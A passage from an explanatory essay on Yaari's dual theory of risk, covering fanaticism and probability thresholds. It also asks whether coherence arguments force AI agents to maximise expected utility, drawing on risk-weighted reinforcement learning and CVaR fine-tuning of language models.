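| First option here | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second option here | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

The second option gives a far greater chance of far more lives. If the distant galaxy is empty, she values both options at zero, and a tie-break favours the second. With the distant lives included, the first option gives a 1.01% chance of at least 1,000 lives in total, while the second gives a 1% chance of any lives. She therefore chooses the first, although she cannot affect the distant galaxy.

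A threshold also permits many choices that look fanatical. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. On its own, the research is worth nothing to a person with the 1% threshold. But suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever she does. The research raises this chance slightly above the threshold, which adds about a billion lives to V, so she funds it instead of the charity. Wherever the threshold is set, f must rise from 0 to 1 above it, and payoffs count linearly, so a tiny increase in probability where f is rising can outweigh any sure gain if the payoff is large enough.

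### Tiny chances of vast losses

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) distinguishes positive from negative fanaticism. Negative fanaticism is the view that, for any finite loss and any positive probability, there is some larger loss such that accepting the first loss for certain is better than running that risk of the larger one. Giving weight to small risks is often ordinary prudence. In Russell's example, Kayla misses her mother's birthday because her cough has a small chance of being COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. But the negative fanatic sets no lower limit on the probabilities that can justify such sacrifices.

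In the dual theory, a worst outcome with probability p has weight 1 − f(1 − p). If f(p) = p², this weight is 2p − p², or about twice the probability when the outcome is rare. An agent with this f would accept the certain loss of one life to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing slightly more than 500,000 lives. An expected value maximiser would do so only if the possible loss exceeded a million lives.

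No risk-averse follower of the dual theory can avoid negative fanaticism. Even weak risk aversion implies that f(1 − p) ≤ 1 − p, so a worst outcome with probability p always has a weight of at least p. Under the threshold function above, a person therefore ignores a 1% chance of a vast gain but gives a 1% chance of a vast loss a weight of slightly more than 1%.

The dual theory avoids both forms of fanaticism only if f is flat at both ends, for example zero up to 1% and equal to 1 from 99% upward. If f rises in a straight line between those points, V is the average payoff after removing the best 1% and the worst 1% of the distribution. Someone who ranks gambles by this V is no longer risk-averse, even in the weak sense. She would rather run a 1% risk of losing everyone on Earth than a 1.01% risk of losing one person. This example supports Beckstead and Thomas's view that timidity about losses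 is especially implausible because it goes with extreme risk-seeking.

### Wilkinson's defence and Barrett's reply

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. One of its arguments assumes that multiplying all the payoffs in two prospects by the same factor should not change their ranking. Anyone who accepts this rule and rejects fanaticism must be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. We can find two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no payoff at the lower one is better than even a tiny payoff at the higher one.

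Someone with a bounded utility function can avoid this sensitivity by giving up the rule about scale, but a follower of the dual theory cannot give up that rule, because V always scales with the payoffs. She must either accept fanaticism or have a threshold like the one between 1% and 1.01%. Wilkinson adds that real people cannot estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a threshold a probability falls on.

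He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If the weighting function were flat at both ends, the theory would require this apparent mistake.

Wilkinson's other arguments concern uncertainty about events that nobody can now affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Barrett illustrates the problem with five equally likely cases. A gamble saves 1,000 lives in the first case and none in the others, while a safe option saves one life in every case. Background events that neither option affects add 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives in the five cases. The totals are then 1,000, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the gamble, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the safe option. Ranked from worst to best, the totals differ only at the top, where the gamble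 gives 1,000 instead of 5. A person whose threshold is 20% prefers the safe option if she ignores the background, but is indifferent once she includes it. If she uses the extremes to break ties, she then prefers the gamble.

In another example, a person does not know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley but could find out through years of research. For some kinds of uncertainty, the gamble gives her at least as high a chance as the safe option of exceeding any given total value, and a higher chance of exceeding some totals. She should then prefer the gamble. But whatever she learned from the research, she would no longer prefer it, because adding a known amount to every payoff does not change her ranking. Wilkinson finds it irrational for a person to hold a preference that she knows any result of the research would overturn.

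Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Each of the devil's swaps can look harmless even though the whole series is not. This is a good answer to the complaint that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But for the dual theory, this vagueness means that no single f describes the person's preferences, and every precise version of f still has the sharp boundary that Wilkinson objects to.

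Barrett's reply about background events is stronger. Following Russell, he notes that if value has no upper limit, two principles are inconsistent. The first is that unaffected events never change the ranking of two options. The second is that one prospect is better than another if, for every level of value, it has a better chance of exceeding that level. Gambles like the St Petersburg one create this conflict, which affects fanatics and their opponents alike. Russell adds that restricted versions of such principles can still support fanaticism. Neither point helps the dual theory much. With p², a person is fanatical and still lets unaffected events influence her ranking, because she prefers gains that hedge her uncertainty about those events.

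People who ignore small probabilities can also lose money through a series of choices. In Barrett's example, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners. If they are, the risky box is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or nothing, and the safe box contains $1,000. Otherwise the risky box contains $20 and the safe box $10. Someone with a 5% threshold ignores the 5% chance of $1,000,000 and pays for the safe box. Once she learns whether the boxes are winners, she prefers the risky one either way, and pays again to swap for a box she could have had for free.

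But fanatics can lose more. A fanatic who holds a St Petersburg gamble will pay a little to swap it for another with slightly higher payoffs. Once she learns the outcome of the second gamble, she will pay any finite sum to swap back to the first. With the weighting function p², this happens when the payoffs grow as powers of 4. Barrett reasonably concludes that consistency over time gives no reason to prefer fanaticism.

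Barrett favours a rule that discounts tiny probabilities of making a large difference to what would happen anyway. A person who follows it gives to the charity even if there is already a 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist. But she may prefer one prospect to another that gives the same total outcomes with the same probabilities, which violates Yaari's neutrality axiom. Barrett and Wilkinson both mention risk-weighted utility only in passing, and neither discusses Yaari.

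Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. The dual theory can represent several of these attitudes through different choices of f, but its axioms give no reason to choose an f with a threshold.

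## Does the dual theory show that AI agents need not maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, whatever their goals. An agent that follows the dual theory has orderly preferences but does not maximise expected utility, so it is a good test of this argument.

### The coherence argument

One strategy dominates another if it does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, she pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. She ends up with her original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky holds that every agent whose choices don't fit expected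 utility theory uses dominated strategies in some similar way. A sufficiently advanced AI would not visibly waste resources like this, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves the link between dominated strategies and expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which preferences fit expected utility theory, but it doesn't show what happens to agents with other preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. It also shows only that an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, which need not be the agent's own. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

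In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument into two main premises. The first is that if an agent violates any axiom of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such exploitation. Bales rejects the first premise because philosophers have constructed such trades for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for agents that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some bad outcome, however tiny. This is odd, but not a sure loss, because the penny buys a reduction in risk.

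An agent that follows the dual theory has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, so the gap over continuity does not help it. If its weighting function f is strictly increasing, it never takes a dominated prospect in a single choice. It violates only independence, so the coherence argument can succeed against it only if that violation leads to a sure loss.

### Two trades and a sure loss

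Suppose the agent's weighting function is f(p) = p/(2 − p), which produces the common-ratio reversal. It has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it will receive $3,000, and it values this prospect at $429. A trader offers to replace the prize with an 80% chance of $4,000, for a fee of $10. The agent accepts, because it would then have a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, which it values at $444 before the fee and $434 after it.

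If the agent reaches the second stage, it has an 80% chance of $4,000, which it now values at $2,667. The trader offers to swap the $3,000 back for a fee of $100. A sure $2,900 is better than $2,667, so the agent accepts again. It ends up worse off than if it had never traded, whether or not it reaches the second stage:

| | Reaches the second stage | Does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no trades | $3,000 | $0 |
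| Accepts every offer | $2,890 | −$10 |

The trader could have charged almost $16 for the first swap and $333 for the second. Yudkowsky describes the same pattern with a version of the Allais gambles, in which someone pays a penny to flip a switch and another penny to flip it back.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The agent loses money only because it abandons its plan. Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, bases his discussion of this point on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan it ranked highest at the outset. Consequentialism here requires the agent to consider only what can still happen when it chooses at each stage.

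The proof starts with an agent that prefers A to B. With probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will receive C. If it gets to choose, C is no longer possible, so by consequentialism it takes A. By dynamic consistency, its best plan at the outset must also have been to take A. It therefore prefers a chance p of A (otherwise C) to the same chance of B (otherwise C), as the independence axiom requires.

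An agent that violates independence must therefore give up one of Hammond's conditions, and it can do so in several ways. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best and drops it when its preferences change, so it makes both trades and takes the sure loss.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it will carry out. It knows that if it buys the first swap, it will also buy the second. It values that sequence at $404, so it keeps its original prospect, which it values at $429. It avoids the loss, but it does not follow the plan it ranks highest, which is to buy the first swap and refuse the second.

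A resolute chooser, a type the philosopher Edward McClennen described in 1990, adopts that best plan, worth $434, and sticks to it. It pays $10 for the first swap and refuses the second, although it would prefer $2,900 for certain if it considered only what could still happen.

Kendiukhov originally wrote that sophisticated choosers are also immune to exploitation. Thornley commented that, by the usual definition, an agent is open to exploitation if it pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

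Suppose an agent that follows the dual theory has an 80% chance of $4,000 if it reaches the second stage, and knows that it will then be able to swap this for a sure $3,000 at no charge. It foresees that it will swap, so it values its position at $429. It would pay $10 now to cancel the offer, because this raises the value to $434. But it could have had the same chance of $4,000 without paying, by refusing the swap later.

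Resolute choice also avoids this loss, but Thornley cites an objection to it by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If a resolute chooser still prefers the sure $2,900 when it reaches the second stage, it is acting against its own preferences. If it no longer prefers the $2,900, its preferences have changed, so its success does not vindicate the original ones. Kendiukhov replies that an agent can have unchanging preferences about the whole course of events. The agent in the example would still count the 75% chance of never reaching the second stage after reaching it. This is consistent, but it means that two agents with the same weighting function and the same options may choose differently because of events that could have happened to them but did not.

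Gustafsson's objection is serious if the question is what rationality requires. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, since a machine could carry out a plan whether or not philosophers consider that rational. Kendiukhov also links resolute choice to updateless decision theory, a proposal from AI safety research in which an agent follows the policy that was best before it made any observations.

Kendiukhov's main example of a resolute agent maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. A commenter objected that this agent would choose exactly like an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, who satisfies independence. Kendiukhov disagrees. Yaari's theory, which Kendiukhov's post does not mention, would have been a safer example, because nobody disputes that it violates independence.

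### Reinforcement learning with weighted returns

Researchers have built AI systems that use Yaari's formula. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and most methods estimate the average total reward, or return, that follows each action. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the return at every rank, from worst to best. Their agent compares actions by averaging the estimated returns at 32 randomly drawn ranks. Drawing low ranks more often makes the agent risk-averse, with no other change to the network.

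Dabney and colleagues cite Yaari and state his dual axiom, but they wrongly describe utility functions and probability weighting as "two fundamentally equivalent approaches" to risk. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, never changes a dual-theory ranking. Expected-utility rankings have both properties only if the utility function is linear, so the two theories agree completely only for risk-neutral agents.

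These agents are sophisticated choosers, at least in design. The network estimates the returns from an action on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing by the same weighted rule, and at each step the agent considers only rewards still to come. The design therefore does not rule out an agent paying the $10 fee to cancel a future offer.

Dabney and colleagues tested several weightings on six Atari games (Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders) and judged every agent by its average score. Two risk-averse agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious one, which considered only the worst tenth of returns, did somewhat worse than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one on three games. A weighting function fitted to human choices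 made almost no difference.

An agent that truly maximised its average score could not lose to another agent on that measure, so the gains on Asterix and Assault must come from imperfections in learning. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help an agent survive longer, which often leads to more reward. The experiment shows that designers can build agents with dual preferences that play well, but nobody in it tried to exploit them.

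### CVaR and language models

The agent that considers only the worst tenth of returns maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR is a dual-theory value whose weighting function f is zero up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1, with f(p) = (p − 1 + α)/α. If a prospect pays 0, 40 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the worst half of its outcomes consists of a 0.2 chance of 0 and a 0.3 chance of 40, which average 24. Yaari's formula with α = 0.5 gives the same result, since f(0.8) × 40 = 0.6 × 40 = 24.

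The function with a 1% threshold, which avoids fanaticism about gains, is CVaR with α = 0.99. With α = 0.1, the agent ignores the best 90% of outcomes, so it may choose a dominated prospect if it differs from the better one only in those outcomes.

Developers often fine-tune a language model to produce responses that score well with a separate reward model, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual aim is a high average score, which allows many good responses to make up for a rare harmful one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead maximised CVaR, and trained a single model whose users can choose α. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. They trained it at five risk levels between 0.1 and 0.9, then tested it at levels in between. These are its scores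 on a test of harmful responses, where higher is safer:

| Model | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Fine-tuned only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fine-tuned only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each α tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |

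The adjustable model almost matches the models trained separately for each level. Caution also doesn't seem to worsen results on this test, since training on the worst tenth gives better results than training at 0.9 in both columns. In a task of writing positive film reviews, the model trained at 0.9 scored higher on the worst 80%, by 0.89 to 0.79, but results varied too much between runs for this to be strong evidence that caution lowers scores. Liu and colleagues report that the method also works with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

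These models are further from Yaari's agent than the formula suggests. For a given prompt, the only source of chance is the model's random choice among responses. If training could produce any distribution of responses, the distribution with the best average would give every response the same score after the penalty. Its worst responses would score as well as its best, so it would be optimal at every α. The risk level matters only because real models and training cannot produce every distribution. The tests also measure harm in the text a model writes, so they do not show how it would choose between gambles.

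*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader family, spectral risk measures, which give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. If we treat harm as a negative payoff, these are dual-theory values with a convex f. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to be as helpful as possible on average, subject to a constraint on the whole distribution of harm. The model therefore has a risk-averse limit on harm but a risk-neutral goal, so it does not follow the dual theory overall.

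The model that scored harm in training judged 97% of responses safe when the constraint used CVaR, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm, and 55% before either kind of training. The CVaR version had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF but a lower one among its most harmful responses, as expected, because CVaR gives weight only to those responses. It also tended to be less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, a separate AI judge preferred the CVaR version's responses in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

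Both groups take their measures from work on financial risk and reinforcement learning, and neither builds on Yaari's axioms.

### Would advanced AI keep such preferences?

Even if developers build an AI with dual preferences, later training may remove them. Bales concludes that the pressure to make AI competent would push it towards expected utility, but only to a limited extent. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. To exploit an agent, someone must know its preferences and control what it is offered. In the example above, the trader must know f and be present at both stages. Someone with that much power could often cheat the agent more easily by lying to it, which satisfying the axioms would not prevent. Satisfying them fully also takes computation and training effort that could improve the AI in other ways. Bales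 still expects the pressure to bring AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

An AI that designs its own successor might also have reason to pass on its preferences. Bales makes this point about circular preferences, but it also applies to the dual theory. Unless the AI is risk-neutral, no utility function reproduces all its choices, so a successor that maximised expected utility would sometimes do things the original AI considers worse. A resolute successor with the same f would carry out its plans and would never need to pay $10 to cancel a future offer. Pressure to avoid exploitation could therefore lead an AI to choose resolutely while still violating independence.

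It might be hard to tell such an AI from an expected utility maximiser. When a resolute agent faces a choice that had only a small probability of arising, its decision barely changes G, the graph of its overall prospects. The agent then ranks its options very nearly by expected utility, with a utility function whose slope at payoff t is f′(G(t)). If it maximises CVaR with α = 0.1, this function increases up to the tenth percentile of its overall payoffs and is flat above that. The function changes with the agent's overall prospects, so an observer would need to compare choices made under very different prospects to detect the difference.

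The LessWrong post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* raises a similar possibility about AI in general, comparing it to the way a sphere looks flat from close up. It also suggests that an economy may be a stable optimiser that violates independence. People who care about some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it does not happen. What the economy pursues in that case depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. The post's author offers this only as a possible example, and knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from invaders or thieves, or of how a mind that maximises expected utility could hold together.
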